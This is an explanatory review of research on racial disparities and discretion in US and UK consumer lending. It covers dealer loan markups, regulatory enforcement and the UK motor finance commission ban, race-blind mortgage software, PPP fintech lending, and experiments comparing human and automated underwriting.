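Lenders settled the class actions between 2003 and 2006, and markup caps of 2 to 2.5 percentage points followed. Caps that low rule out the "home runs" in Cohen's records. On the $30,000 loan in the earlier example, a 5-point markup would cost the buyer about $4,300 over five years, while a 2-point markup would cost her about $1,700.

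But a cap doesn't change who pays a markup. Suppose 30% of White buyers and 50% of Black buyers pay 2 points, another 1% of White buyers and 5% of Black buyers pay 6 points, and everyone else pays nothing. White buyers pay 0.66 points on average and Black buyers 1.30, a gap of 64 basis points. If the lender then caps markups at 2 points, the averages fall to 0.62 and 1.10, which leaves a gap of 48 basis points, three-quarters of the original. A cap of 1 point would halve the remaining gap, provided that dealers did not start charging markups to more people.

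The loans in Lanning's study were made after the settlements, and Black borrowers still most often paid the usual maximum. A later study in *Marketing Science*, which Smith (2024) summarises, found that dealers were more likely to charge a markup to women than to men, and to minority customers than to others. Older caps had not closed the gap either. Nissan's finance company had a 3-point cap, yet it had the largest racial gap in Cohen's table.

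### Enforcement from 2013

In March 2013 the CFPB issued a bulletin that held lenders responsible for racial gaps in the interest rates on their loans, even when a dealer had set the final rate. In December it ordered Ally Financial, formerly General Motors' finance company, to pay $98 million in damages and penalties. Actions against other lenders followed. The bulletin still let dealers add markups, but it gave lenders a strong reason to watch how dealers used them.

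Butler, Mayer and Weston (2021), in *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, studied car lending before and after this change. Credit bureau records show what people borrow and whether they repay, but not their race. Butler and colleagues therefore linked them to mortgage records, which do show race, by matching mortgages on six features, including the year, census tract and amount. They matched 69% of the eligible mortgages in a 1% sample of US credit records, which gave them a panel of about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017. Using the race recorded by mortgage lenders avoided the errors of inferring it from names and addresses. Everyone in the panel had taken out a mortgage without a co-borrower between 2010 and 2016, so their credit was better than average.

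Car lenders do not report whom they refuse, so Butler and colleagues counted an applicant as successful if a lender checked her credit for a car loan and she opened one in the same year. On this measure, Black and Hispanic applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to succeed than White applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and neighbourhoods. A credit score 26 points lower would have had about the same effect. The gap was 2.4 points among subprime applicants, who have low credit scores. Butler and colleagues estimate that more than 80,000 minority applicants a year fail to get a car loan they would have got if they were White.

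Without controls for credit quality, the gap was three times as large, at 4.5 points, so a study that lacked credit scores would have greatly exaggerated it. The measure also counts buyers who walk away from an expensive offer as unsuccessful, so part of the gap may come from high prices rather than refusals. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because minority applicants who ended up without a loan had made slightly more applications than White applicants who ended up without one.

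Some of these people also applied for credit cards in the same year, and card companies mostly decide by algorithm. If minority applicants had weaknesses that car lenders could see and researchers could not, card companies should have been wary of them too. But card companies raised minority applicants' credit limits by as much as White applicants'. Butler and colleagues conclude that the human part of car lending causes the difference. The comparison supports their conclusion but can't prove it, because a card company has no car to repossess and may consider different facts. Differences between states also fit their conclusion. The approval gap was 2.8 points in the third of states where people most often searched Google for racial slurs, and 0.9 points elsewhere. The gap was also wider where banks faced little competition, as Becker's theory of prejudice predicts.

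Butler and colleagues compared interest rates on 25,697 car loans from 2011 to 2017. Minority borrowers paid 70 basis points more than comparable White borrowers, which cost the average minority borrower about $410 in present value. This gap is more than three times the average gap in markups that Lanning found, so markups alone probably don't account for it. Dealers can also influence the buy rate. Butler and colleagues quote a finance officer in Virginia who told a White tester that he would do "a little bit of begging" to get the tester the rate for a higher credit score.

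Some of the 70 basis points may not be discrimination. The credit records do not show what car a person bought, and loans on used cars tend to cost more. The gap was widest for the smallest loans, which are probably for used cars. It was 18 basis points among borrowers with good credit whose loans were large enough that the car was almost certainly new. That is close to the racial gaps in markup that both Lanning and the industry's own study reported, and is the safer estimate of the gap between two people buying similar cars.

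The default records point towards bias. If lenders charged minority borrowers more because they were riskier, those borrowers should have defaulted more often. In the whole sample they defaulted slightly less, though the difference could easily be chance. Among subprime borrowers, the default rate was 2.3 percentage points lower for minority borrowers, a difference unlikely to be chance. Subprime borrowers suit an outcome test best because they are closest to the line between approval and refusal. The test still relies on averages, but Butler and colleagues argue that this makes it conservative, because minority applicants were on average less creditworthy and an even-handed lender would expect more defaults from them. Gaebler and Goel also accept lower approvals combined with fewer defaults as evidence of discrimination, as long as their condition about the spread of risk holds.

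Butler and colleagues measured the effect of enforcement by comparing 2011–2013 with 2014–2017. The extra interest that minority borrowers paid fell nearly 60%, from 84 to 35 basis points. There had been no clear trend before 2013, and most of the drop came between 2013 and 2014. The drop was concentrated in counties where non-bank lenders, such as the finance arms of car makers, had the largest share of car loans. These lenders work through dealers and were the CFPB's main target. Elsewhere the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. A general improvement in the economy or in attitudes would not easily explain this difference between counties.

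Cheaper loans for minority borrowers did not lead to more refusals. The approval gap narrowed from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points. That change could be chance, but the gap would be expected to widen if lenders had needed the extra interest to make the loans profitable.

But the estimated fall of 49 basis points is probably too large to be an effect on markups alone, because it is more than twice the whole Black–White markup gap that Lanning measured for the years up to 2013. Lenders may have changed their buy rates too, or the lenders in Lanning's data may have had smaller gaps than the rest of the market. The estimate could also be too high, and the size of the change is less certain than its direction and timing.

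In 2018 Congress passed a joint resolution that nullified the bulletin. The data end in 2017, so they can't show whether the gap widened again. A 2022 revision of the paper, *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, has the same main estimates but describes the 60% as a fall in "unexplained racial differences" instead of discrimination. That is more accurate, given what the credit records leave out.

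### Banks that stopped paying for markups

Several US banks went further and removed dealers' discretion over the interest rate, setting the final rate themselves and paying the dealer a fixed percentage of the amount borrowed. Jiang, Wei and colleagues, in *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto Loan Market*, found that these banks' interest rates fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. The banks lost market share among the low-score customers despite charging them less, and gained it among the high-score customers despite charging them more.

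The dealer's choice of lender would explain this result. Suppose a bank pays the dealer a flat 3% on a $30,000 loan, or $900. If a customer would accept a 2-point markup, the dealer can earn about $1,200 by sending her to a lender that still shares markups, so he does, and she never learns that the bank would have charged her less. A customer with excellent credit might accept only half a point, worth about $300 to the dealer, so he sends her to the bank for the $900. The customers who would benefit most from the flat fee are therefore the least likely to get it. Nissan's finance company had lost business in a similar way in 1992.

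If every lender has to follow the same rule, a dealer can't avoid it by sending the customer to another lender. The experience of individual banks is therefore a poor guide to what a market-wide ban on markups would do.

### A simulated ban on the whole market

Grunewald and colleagues studied that question with a model of the US market, estimated from loan records and dealers' contracts with lenders. In the model, lenders compete for loans, and dealers set the prices of the car and the loan together. The model takes into account that buyers respond less to finance charges than to car prices. Grunewald and colleagues then removed the dealers' discretion, let the lenders set the final interest rates, and calculated how all the prices would change.

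Car prices respond because the dealer earns money on both the car and the loan. Suppose a buyer minds a dollar of finance charges only as much as 60 cents on the price of the car. The dealer can take $600 off the car and add $1,000 in interest, and the buyer will think the deal is just as good. If the dealer keeps 70% of the added interest, it gains $700 and gives up $600. The lender gets the other $300, and the buyer is $400 worse off. A ban on markups removes the dealer's reason to discount the car. If the dealer then raises the price by $600, the buyer still saves $1,000 in interest, so she gains $400, much less than the drop in her loan costs.

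In the November 2020 version of their paper, Grunewald and colleagues found that a ban would bring large gains in consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. A ban would probably help buyers who can't bargain more than those who can, because they now pay for the discounts that other buyers negotiate. A buyer who can bring a rival loan offer pays little or no markup today, so a ban would save her almost nothing in interest, and she might still face a higher car price.

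The result depends heavily on the model. In a version from April of the same year, Grunewald and colleagues concluded the opposite, that ending discretion would raise total prices and leave consumers worse off. Both versions start from the same evidence about how buyers respond to finance charges, so the difference must come from elsewhere in the analysis, such as how lenders would set rates once dealers no longer did. The finding that buyers overlook finance charges is therefore much firmer than the predicted gain from a ban.

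### The British ban

In 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned discretionary commission on car finance, which let a broker, usually the car dealer, adjust the customer's interest rate to earn a higher commission. The British evidence concerns overcharging in general and does not compare racial groups.

Loans with discretionary commission were more expensive. According to the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026), they had an average annual percentage rate (APR) of 13.6% between April 2007 and March 2014, while other car loans averaged 8.3%. From April 2014 to March 2025 the averages were 10.5% and 9.1%. These are raw averages, and different kinds of customer may have taken the two kinds of loan. The later gap is probably also understated, because the loans without discretionary commission include those from 2022 onwards, when interest rates in general were much higher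 and discretionary commission no longer existed.

The FCA therefore made a separate estimate from loans between 2017 and 2021, comparing discretionary commission with flat fees. It put the average loss at 17% of the APR, so a customer who paid 10.5% should have paid about 8.7%. Reliable data on loans before 2014 were scarce, so for those loans the FCA chose 21%, roughly midway between 17% and the 26% that would on average have repaid the whole commission. The 21% figure is a judgement, though the FCA gave reasons for expecting a greater loss in those years, including the wider gap in average APRs.

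What lenders owed on earlier loans remained in dispute after the ban. On 1 August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on several borrowers' claims, including one by a customer named Johnson against the lender FirstRand. The court held that Johnson's relationship with FirstRand was unfair because the lender had paid the dealer a very high commission and had a contractual tie with it, and he had not been properly told about either.

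In March 2026 the FCA responded with an industry-wide compensation scheme. It covers loans from April 2007 to November 2024 on which the lender failed to tell the customer about discretionary commission, a high commission, or a tie that gave the lender exclusivity or first refusal. The FCA estimated that 12.1 million agreements would qualify and that lenders would pay £7.5 billion if three-quarters of eligible customers took part. The average payment would be £829. About 10.6 million of the agreements, roughly a third of all car finance agreements in the period, involved discretionary commission.

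Most customers would receive the average of their estimated loss and the commission, plus interest. On a £10,000 loan over four years at 10.5%, cutting the rate to 8.7% would have saved the borrower about £375. If the dealer received £700 in commission, the borrower would get about £540 before interest. The FCA also set upper limits, which reduce the payment in about a third of cases. Around 90,000 customers whose cases closely resemble Johnson's would get back the whole commission with interest. No upper limit applies to them, according to Grant Thornton's *FCA motor finance redress scheme*. Customers get nothing for discretionary commission if the dealer could adjust the rate but did not use that power to earn more.

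The scheme also covers loans made for more than three years after the ban, because a dealer who can't change the interest rate can still choose the lender. A large fixed commission gives the dealer a reason to choose the lender that pays the most, as American dealers seem to have done when some banks switched to flat fees. About 2.6 million of the eligible agreements involved a high commission that the lender had not properly disclosed, and 1.1 million involved an undisclosed tie. Some of these overlap with the discretionary cases.

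As of early December 2026, lenders do not have to pay anything under the scheme, because the Upper Tribunal suspended the duty to calculate and pay compensation in July. The tribunal is hearing challenges from three lenders, the finance companies of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole, and from a consumer group, Consumer Voice. The hearing is due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*. The tribunal had postponed it to allow expert evidence and make the FCA explain its calculations, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*. The FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 if it wins and nobody appeals. If it loses, customers may have to pursue individual complaints.

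On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised a small group of loans when it calculated the 17%. It found the mistake while preparing its response to the legal challenges, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). Wraight's *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (2026) gives the FCA's first estimate of the effect as less than one percentage point either side of 17% and under £10 per agreement on average. The FCA also asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers to its own customers. An error of that size hardly changes the evidence that discretionary commission cost borrowers money, but it matters in court because the tribunal has to examine the calculation and two of the challengers were due to submit expert evidence the day after the FCA's admission.

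British lenders provided a record £41 billion of motor finance in 2025, four years after the ban, so fears that restricting dealers would sharply reduce car lending look weak so far. That total doesn't show how the ban affected prices, and lending might have grown faster without it.

### Who sets the price instead

Once dealers can no longer set the interest rate, the lender must, and the lender too may want to charge each customer as much as she will accept. Amaral, Kolsarici and Nediak, in *The impact of discriminatory pricing based on customer risk* (2023), examined this possibility with application and approval data from a North American car lender. In their model, the salesperson chooses a rate within the lender's limits, the lender approves or rejects the application, and the customer accepts or declines the offer. They estimated how each party behaves, then replaced the salesperson's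 choice with a central price for each risk group, calculated to maximise the lender's profit. They optimised the salesperson's commission at the same time, since salespeople could otherwise take customers to a competitor.

Central pricing raised the lender's profit by a double-digit percentage. In this market the lender already had the customer's income and risk tier, so salespeople had little of the extra knowledge that is supposed to justify letting them set prices. People who have just bargained over a car also tend to bargain less over the loan, which further reduces the value of a skilled negotiator.

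High-risk customers would pay more under the central system, because they were less sensitive to price than other customers and the system set prices by willingness to pay as well as expected cost. But customers with low credit scores paid less at the American banks that gave up markups. Removing the dealer's discretion can therefore raise or lower prices for the same kind of borrower, depending on the lender's aim.

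Amaral and colleagues argue that high-risk customers would still benefit, because a lender that earns more on them will approve more of them. That is plausible for customers whom every lender would otherwise have refused, but those who would have got the loan anyway pay more. Amaral and colleagues also expect customers to find risk-based prices fairer than a salesperson's guess. But a customer who accepts a high rate because she thinks it reflects her risk may not realise that part of it reflects her lack of alternatives.

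A central price treats everyone in the same risk group alike, so a dealer could no longer charge a Black customer a 2-point markup and a White customer with the same credit none. Minority borrowers could still pay more on average than White borrowers. They had lower average credit scores in Butler and colleagues' sample, and if that is also true of this lender's customers, a larger share of them would fall into the risk group that pays the extra margin.

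## Loan officers' freedom over approvals, and what automation changed

Loan officers and underwriters decide who can borrow at all, whereas car dealers mainly affect what borrowers pay. US mortgage lenders run most applications through automated underwriting systems that are not allowed to use race. Since 2018 most lenders have had to report both the software's recommendation and their own decision, so mortgage records now include a benchmark for the decisions of loan officers and underwriters.

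### Mortgage lenders and race-blind software

Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of these records to look for racial bias in mortgage approvals. They studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, all for 30-year fixed-rate loans on homes the applicants meant to live in. Each application had gone through Fannie Mae's software or a similar system from Freddie Mac or the FHA.

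| Applicants | Lender's refusal rate | Software's refusal rate | Lender and software disagreed | Average credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8% | 5% | 8% | 726 |
| Black | 18% | 14% | 15% | 685 |
| Hispanic | 11% | 7% | 10% | 703 |
| Asian | 10% | 5% | 8% | 738 |

In every group, lenders turned down more people than the software did, because some applicants could not document their income and others fell short of a lender's own stricter standards, or overlays. Without the discretion to depart from the software, lenders would have refused 14% of Black applicants instead of 18%. But they would also have refused fewer White applicants, so the racial gap in refusals would have narrowed only slightly, to about 9 percentage points.

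Most of the gap therefore comes from facts that the software considers, such as credit scores and debts. Those facts can reflect the effects of discrimination outside lending. For example, if employers reject a worker because of her race, she may fall behind on her debts.

Bhutta and colleagues estimated how much lenders' own decisions add to racial and ethnic gaps in refusals by comparing applicants with similar records. The Black–White gap was 9.1 percentage points before any adjustment and 4.3 points among applicants with the same software recommendation. It fell to 2.0 points after they also controlled for the lender, county, month, credit score, income, debts and loan size relative to the home's value. With the same controls, the gap with White applicants was 0.9 points for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants. The additional controls are needed because some lenders set overlays,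 which are requirements stricter than the software's. A lender that requires a higher credit score than the software does will refuse more Black applicants even if it applies the rule to everyone.

Bhutta and colleagues call these remaining gaps "excess denials". Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the software had approved, and to approve White applicants whom it had not. Biased underwriters would produce this pattern, but so would unbiased ones who had relevant information that was missing from the records.

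### Does unseen risk explain the remaining gap?

The records do not show an applicant's cash reserves, how long she has held her job or how well she can document her income. Bhutta and colleagues used the software to look for racial differences in such facts. The software cannot use race, so any racial gap in its recommendations among applicants with similar records must come from facts that it used and the researchers could not see. The gap was 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants. For Black applicants, it was widest at low credit scores, where lenders' excess denials of Black applicants were also highest.

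Bhutta and colleagues then compared the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused White applicants with the same recorded facts. If minority applicants are weaker in ways that the records don't show, the strictest lenders should have the most excess denials, because they would also be strictest about those unrecorded weaknesses. Excess denials of Black applicants fit this pattern, averaging 3.8 points in the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 in the least strict third. Strict lenders did not seem to attract riskier applicants. In a check of government-backed loans from 48 lenders, borrowers at the stricter lenders fell behind less often, so those lenders' standards probably screened out some real risk.

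This test cannot rule out bias, because a lender that refuses more people also gives biased staff more opportunities to discriminate. Suppose every lender refuses Black applicants 25% more often than similar White applicants, and the two groups have the same unseen risk. A lender that refuses 4% of White applicants will then have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that refuses 16% will have a gap of 4 percentage points. The possibility of bias matters most for Hispanic and Asian applicants, since the software's recommendations gave little sign that they were riskier in unseen ways.

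Bhutta and colleagues claim only that unseen risk explains at least part of the 1 to 2 points. If they are right, disparate treatment accounts for somewhat less than that on average. In the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version, they conclude that differential treatment "plays a more limited role" than earlier research suggested. Their figures support that conclusion for approvals, though some lenders may discriminate much more than the average. At least ten of the 100 largest lenders had excess denials of 4 points or more for some minority group.

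They also looked in places where prejudice should matter most. Excess denials were no larger in counties where a few lenders dominated, but were slightly larger where people more often searched Google for racial slurs. The unexplained gap in the software's recommendations was also larger there, so unobserved risk could explain the difference. Butler and colleagues found a similar pattern in car lending and treated it as evidence of prejudice, but they had no race-blind recommendation to compare it with, which makes their finding harder to interpret.

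Fintech lenders take applications online and automate more of the process than banks do, yet their excess denials of Black applicants were about twice as high as other mortgage lenders'. Either their applicants posed more unseen risk, or reducing human contact did not make treatment more equal.

### Help with the file

Staff can treat applicants differently at other stages as well as at approval. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often attributed excess denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, especially when the applicant was Hispanic or Asian. Unequal help with paperwork, as in the regulators' example of the two couples, could produce this result.

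A survey of recent mortgage borrowers somewhat supports that explanation. Black borrowers were more likely than similar White borrowers to report a delayed closing, and far more likely to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. Black and Asian borrowers were also less satisfied with their lenders. The survey covers only people who got a loan, so it cannot show how many others gave up or failed to get one because of poor service. Bhutta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Frame, Huang and colleagues, which found that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application and get a mortgage when they dealt with a minority loan officer.

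Bhutta and colleagues found less evidence of unequal treatment at two other points. Lenders did not seem to discourage minority customers consistently between the first credit check and the application, and they did not understate minority borrowers' incomes more often than White borrowers'. The difference by race may instead be in the help people get with their paperwork, which an underwriting formula does not control.

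### The Boston study of 1996

The usual point of comparison is a 1996 study by Alicia Munnell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They collected details from credit reports and lenders' worksheets for applications in the Boston area in the early 1990s. Among similar applicants, lenders refused Black and Hispanic people about 8 percentage points more often than White people. This finding became the best-known evidence of discrimination in mortgage lending.

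Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall, from 8 points to between 1 and 2, to better compliance with fair lending law. Differences in method are unlikely to explain all of it, since the Boston researchers also had detailed information about applicants' credit. But the earlier figure covers one metropolitan area, while the later one covers the whole country. In the decades between the two studies, lenders also adopted underwriting software and regulators watched them more closely, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the scrutiny.

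Not all recent research has found that the problem is now small. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2023) found a Black–White gap in refusals of 7 points and estimated that disparate treatment causes at least half of it. That is 3.5 points or more, well above the limit implied by Bhutta and colleagues' figures. They did not control for credit scores or debts, but used changes within each month in the timing of loans to different groups. This method works without complete credit data only if the quality of Black and White applicants does not change differently over the month.

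### How a bonus produced bias at a British lender

A mortgage underwriter's reasons are hard to observe. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a lender where researchers could observe both what staff decided and what their employer paid them for. The lender made small, high-interest loans in 24 branches across the UK. The average first loan was just under £300, and interest rates averaged about 600% a year.

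Loan examiners had narrow discretion. The lender fixed the amount, the interest rate and the repayment schedule. An examiner could only approve or refuse a new applicant whose credit score was above a set minimum. Examiners decided on the spot after a short interview.

Examiners received a salary and a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The lender used such a short period because staff turnover over six months was 62%. But most of its profit came later, from customers who topped up their loans or borrowed again over the next one or two years. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

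The lender assigned new customers to examiners by blind rotation, which allowed Dobbie and colleagues to measure profit on borrowers at the margin of approval. Suppose a strict examiner lends to 60 of 100 native-born applicants and a lenient one lends to 70 of 100 similar applicants. If the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one would, any difference in profit comes from the ten extra borrowers. If that difference is £1,970, the average profit on each extra borrower is £197. This method avoids the problem of averages in Becker's outcome test because it leaves out the borrowers whom both examiners would approve.

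Across 45,507 applications and 254 examiners, the estimated long-run profit from native-born applicants at the margin of approval was £197. For immigrants at the margin, it was £570 higher. Among older applicants at the margin, it was about £348 higher than the £340 for younger ones. Men and women did not differ significantly. By the lender's own standard of long-run profit, its examiners were refusing too many immigrants and older people.

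The bonus can explain this even if examiners are not prejudiced. Suppose an examiner approves people with less than a 45% chance of early default. A native-born applicant has a 43% chance and would bring in £200 over two years, while an immigrant has a 47% chance and would bring in £500. The examiner does better by approving the first and refusing the second, although the lender would gain more from the second. Dobbie and colleagues found that immigrants and older people were more profitable than others with the same predicted risk of early default. They suggest that these customers had less money in reserve, so an unexpected bill was more likely to make them miss a payment, but lacked the data to test this.

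Two other findings support their explanation. The lender matched immigrants with examiners of the same ethnic background, which makes hostility towards them less likely. The examiners were also almost as good as a machine-learning model at avoiding early default, which their bonus rewarded, but they ranked applicants for long-run profit worse than a random draw would have.

A further test, based on early default, is less conclusive. If the bonus was the only cause, early default rates at the margin should have been the same for immigrant and native-born applicants, and for older and younger ones. Dobbie and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either comparison. But older applicants at the margin defaulted about 14 percentage points less often than younger ones, an estimate too imprecise to show whether the gap was real. Examiners may therefore have held older applicants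 to a higher standard even on the measure that determined the examiners' own bonuses.

Dobbie and colleagues also calculated that if a model trained on long-run profit made the decisions, profit would rise by about £163 (61%) per applicant at the margin and £55 (21%) per applicant overall. These gains assume that the model correctly predicts the profit from rejected applicants, which nobody can check. They found no bias against immigrants or older people in the model's predictions. The model did not depend much on knowing applicants' nationality, age and sex. In one comparison, rejecting a further 8.5% of applicants would have raised profit by £38 per applicant with the full model and by £33 with a model that ignored those characteristics. When stricter examiners rejected that many more people, profit fell by £29.

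Most of the improvement would come from changing the objective. A model trained to avoid early default would have ranked applicants much as the lender's examiners did, and immigrants would probably have fared little better. The narrow limits on examiners' discretion did not help immigrants either, because they did not change the examiners' goal.

A decision that is fairer by this standard may not be good for the borrower. The lender's profit comes from people who keep borrowing at around 600% interest, and Dobbie and colleagues could not estimate whether customers gained from the loans. Some of the immigrants examiners turned away may have been better off without a loan.

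### Pandemic loans without credit risk

The mortgage and payday studies had to account for differences in borrowers' risk. Private lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) bore none of that risk because the federal government guaranteed the loans in full. Congress set up the programme in March 2020 to help small businesses through the pandemic, and it provided more than $800 billion. Each loan was a fixed percentage of the firm's payroll, and the other terms were the same for everyone, so lenders could not charge Black owners more or offer them less. Because of the guarantee, they also had no reason to use race to predict default.

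Lenders did have to decide whom to serve first. Some received 100 or even 1,000 times their normal number of applications, and the government gave no specific guidance on the order in which to process them. A bank's staff might decide which file to open next, and a firm whose file was left until last might get nothing.

In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied first loans made before 24 February 2021, when new rules gave priority to small and minority-owned firms. They inferred the race of 4.2 million borrowers from owners' names and locations. Loan officers usually had only the same clues, so using inferred race is less of a drawback here than in most studies. The results were also similar for owners who had stated their race.

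Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% of loans from small banks. Software spending by bank branches followed the same order, and small banks were the least automated.

The lenders also differ in many other ways, so Howell and colleagues looked at small banks that automated during the programme by having a software company process applications. Before the change, Black-owned firms received 4.4% of these banks' loans. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that kept their old methods. This is the study's best evidence that automation itself made a difference, because it compares each bank with its own earlier record.

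### Smaller loans, wider reach and less human judgement

Automation could have had this effect in three ways, and only one concerns discretion.

Automation makes small loans profitable by lowering the cost of processing them. If a lender earns a fee of 5% and spends $1,000 of staff time on each application, it loses $500 on a $10,000 loan and makes $4,000 on a $100,000 loan. An automated lender that spends $100 per application makes money on both. Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans, so they would benefit even if no banker had ever treated them unfairly.

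Online lenders also reach places where banks have few branches, and Black-owned firms were more likely to be in those places. This explanation also doesn't require anyone to judge an individual firm differently.

The last possibility is that automation removed staff's chance to favour some applicants over others. To isolate this effect, Howell and colleagues controlled for loan size, location, industry and other features of the firm. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have a fintech loan before these controls and 12.1 points more likely after them. The controls therefore explained about 70% of the difference between lenders, but less than 30% of the change within the banks that automated, where they reduced the estimated effect of automation from 6 points to 4.3. The remaining 4.3 points is nearly as large as the entire share of those banks' loans that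 went to Black-owned firms before automation.

That remainder could partly reflect something other than human judgement, such as a change in who applied, but the link with racial hostility makes judgement a more likely cause. Howell and colleagues used six measures of hostility or separation, including racist Google searches, tests of attitudes and housing segregation. With the same controls, Black-owned firms in areas where these measures were high relied more on fintech lenders and were less likely to borrow from small banks than those in other areas. Automating a bank also had a larger effect where the measures were high.

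Data from Lendio, an online marketplace, make it possible to separate lenders' decisions from Black owners' possible preference for fintech lenders. Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders almost at random, and applicants could not choose between them. At fintech lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely to get the loan as similar firms. At conventional lenders they were 3.9 percentage points less likely, a relative difference of about 12%. A Black-owned firm whose application went to a conventional lender was also 5.8 points more likely than a similar firm to end up with no PPP loan from any lender, so automation affected whether firms got help at all.

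Banks also served their existing customers first, but this did not explain the racial gap among the about 170,000 borrowers whose bank statements Howell and colleagues could examine. Black-owned and other firms had similar banking relationships, and the gap came from firms that borrowed from a lender other than their usual bank. The statements came from Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents and employs one of the researchers. They covered only firms that had previously applied to a fintech lender, so this test is weaker than the one with Lendio.

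*Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the four largest banks had no significant racial gap after allowing for differences between firms, while small and medium-sized banks still did. It also presents the study as evidence that machine learning can level the playing field for borrowers. That goes too far, because the software checked payrolls and moved applications along but did not have to predict who would repay. A model that estimates risk can make errors that never arose in this programme.

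Fintech lenders may also have done well in the PPP and badly in the mortgage data because PPP loans carried no risk for lenders. Anyone who met the program's rules could have the loan, so applicants needed little more than faster and more uniform processing. A mortgage lender has to verify income, value the house and decide how much risk to accept. Where the law doesn't fix the terms, a lender can also approve more Black borrowers but charge them more.

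### A random choice between a person and a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) has the cleanest comparison of human and automated underwriting. From 2013, a large US car lender randomly assigned each application to either a human underwriter or a program that did all of the underwriting. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans. Most of the borrowers had poor credit, and interest rates averaged about 19%.

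The underwriter in this market both selects and prices loans, bidding against other lenders for each one. Jansen and colleagues could see how loans performed but not what would have happened to applicants who went elsewhere.

In the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, loans approved by human underwriters earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested. The program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an increase of 10.2%. Its borrowers also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points or 6.8%, even though their interest rates were 44 basis points higher. On a $15,000 loan over five years, the higher rate adds about $220 to what the borrower pays. The experiment shows that automation was better for the lender, but not that it was better for borrowers.

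The advantage was greatest for difficult cases. According to Jansen and colleagues, the program earned 5.3 points more than human underwriters on borrowers with low credit scores and high debts, and between 1.8 and 2.6 points more on borrowers with low debts. Defenders of discretion usually predict the opposite, since they expect complicated applicants to benefit most from a person's judgement.

The lender imposed extra conditions on risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to offer them a low rate had to keep the loan below that limit. Human underwriters' loans clustered just under it. After three years, borrowers in that range had defaulted 8 percentage points less often if the program, rather than a human, had made the loan. Human underwriters had also charged these borrowers less, which helped them win business that earned them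 commission. They had complied with the limit but still taken on the risks it was meant to prevent. Car dealers did something similar when they charged Black borrowers the maximum markup that a cap allowed.

Elsewhere the cause is less clear, because the underwriters and the program followed different rules. The lender gave its underwriters guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own rate. The program used an equation estimated from past loans, so it could distinguish between borrowers in the same tier. Human underwriters might also have done better with the equation. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, similarly asked whether the program succeeded because of better incentives or better use of information.

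Rates set by people varied more than automated ones among borrowers with the same recorded facts, which is a sign of discretion, but the difference was only about 0.06 standard deviations. The randomised experiment is therefore strong evidence about replacing an entire human process with an automated one, but much weaker evidence about how much harm the underwriters' discretion caused.

The study also provides little evidence about discrimination, because its data did not include borrowers' race. Jansen and colleagues found that the program's profit advantage did not vary with the racial make-up of the area around the dealership. But this check could easily miss a racial difference in who got loans, because many customers live outside that area and equal gains in profit could still go with unequal treatment.

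### When past data stopped being a good guide

The experiment took place in stable economic conditions. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied what happened to automated car lending when COVID-19 arrived. The models were trained on earlier loans, so their data didn't cover sudden mass layoffs or credit scores that looked healthy because lenders had let people postpone payments.

Some lenders in Khoei's data sent many more applications to software, rather than to people, once a credit score passed a certain threshold. To compare the two methods fairly, Khoei looked at borrowers just above and just below those thresholds, who were otherwise similar. Before the pandemic, the two methods produced similar default rates. Most of the thresholds were at fairly high scores, where Jansen and colleagues had also found little advantage for automation. After the pandemic began, borrowers approved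 by software defaulted more often than those approved by people.

Human underwriters had responded by making smaller loans, shortening repayment periods and lending less relative to the car's value. Khoei suggests they also anticipated job losses in the industries most at risk. People usually defend discretion as a way to handle unforeseen changes like this one. But interest rates also rose on automated loans relative to the others, which may explain part of the difference in defaults, because higher payments are harder to keep up with.

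Khoei also compared lenders that had automated everything with lenders that used both methods. Defaults rose more at the fully automated lenders, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. The two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the one around the thresholds. But it covers the riskier borrowers, for whom automation was most useful in the earlier experiment, and it suggests that automation's advantage can reverse in a crisis.

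Khoei studied defaults and did not test whether underwriters used their judgement equally for customers of different races. Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting sent only slightly more applications to human underwriters during the pandemic, because those underwriters were already busy and hiring and training new ones took time.

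## Algorithmic lenders that price on more than risk

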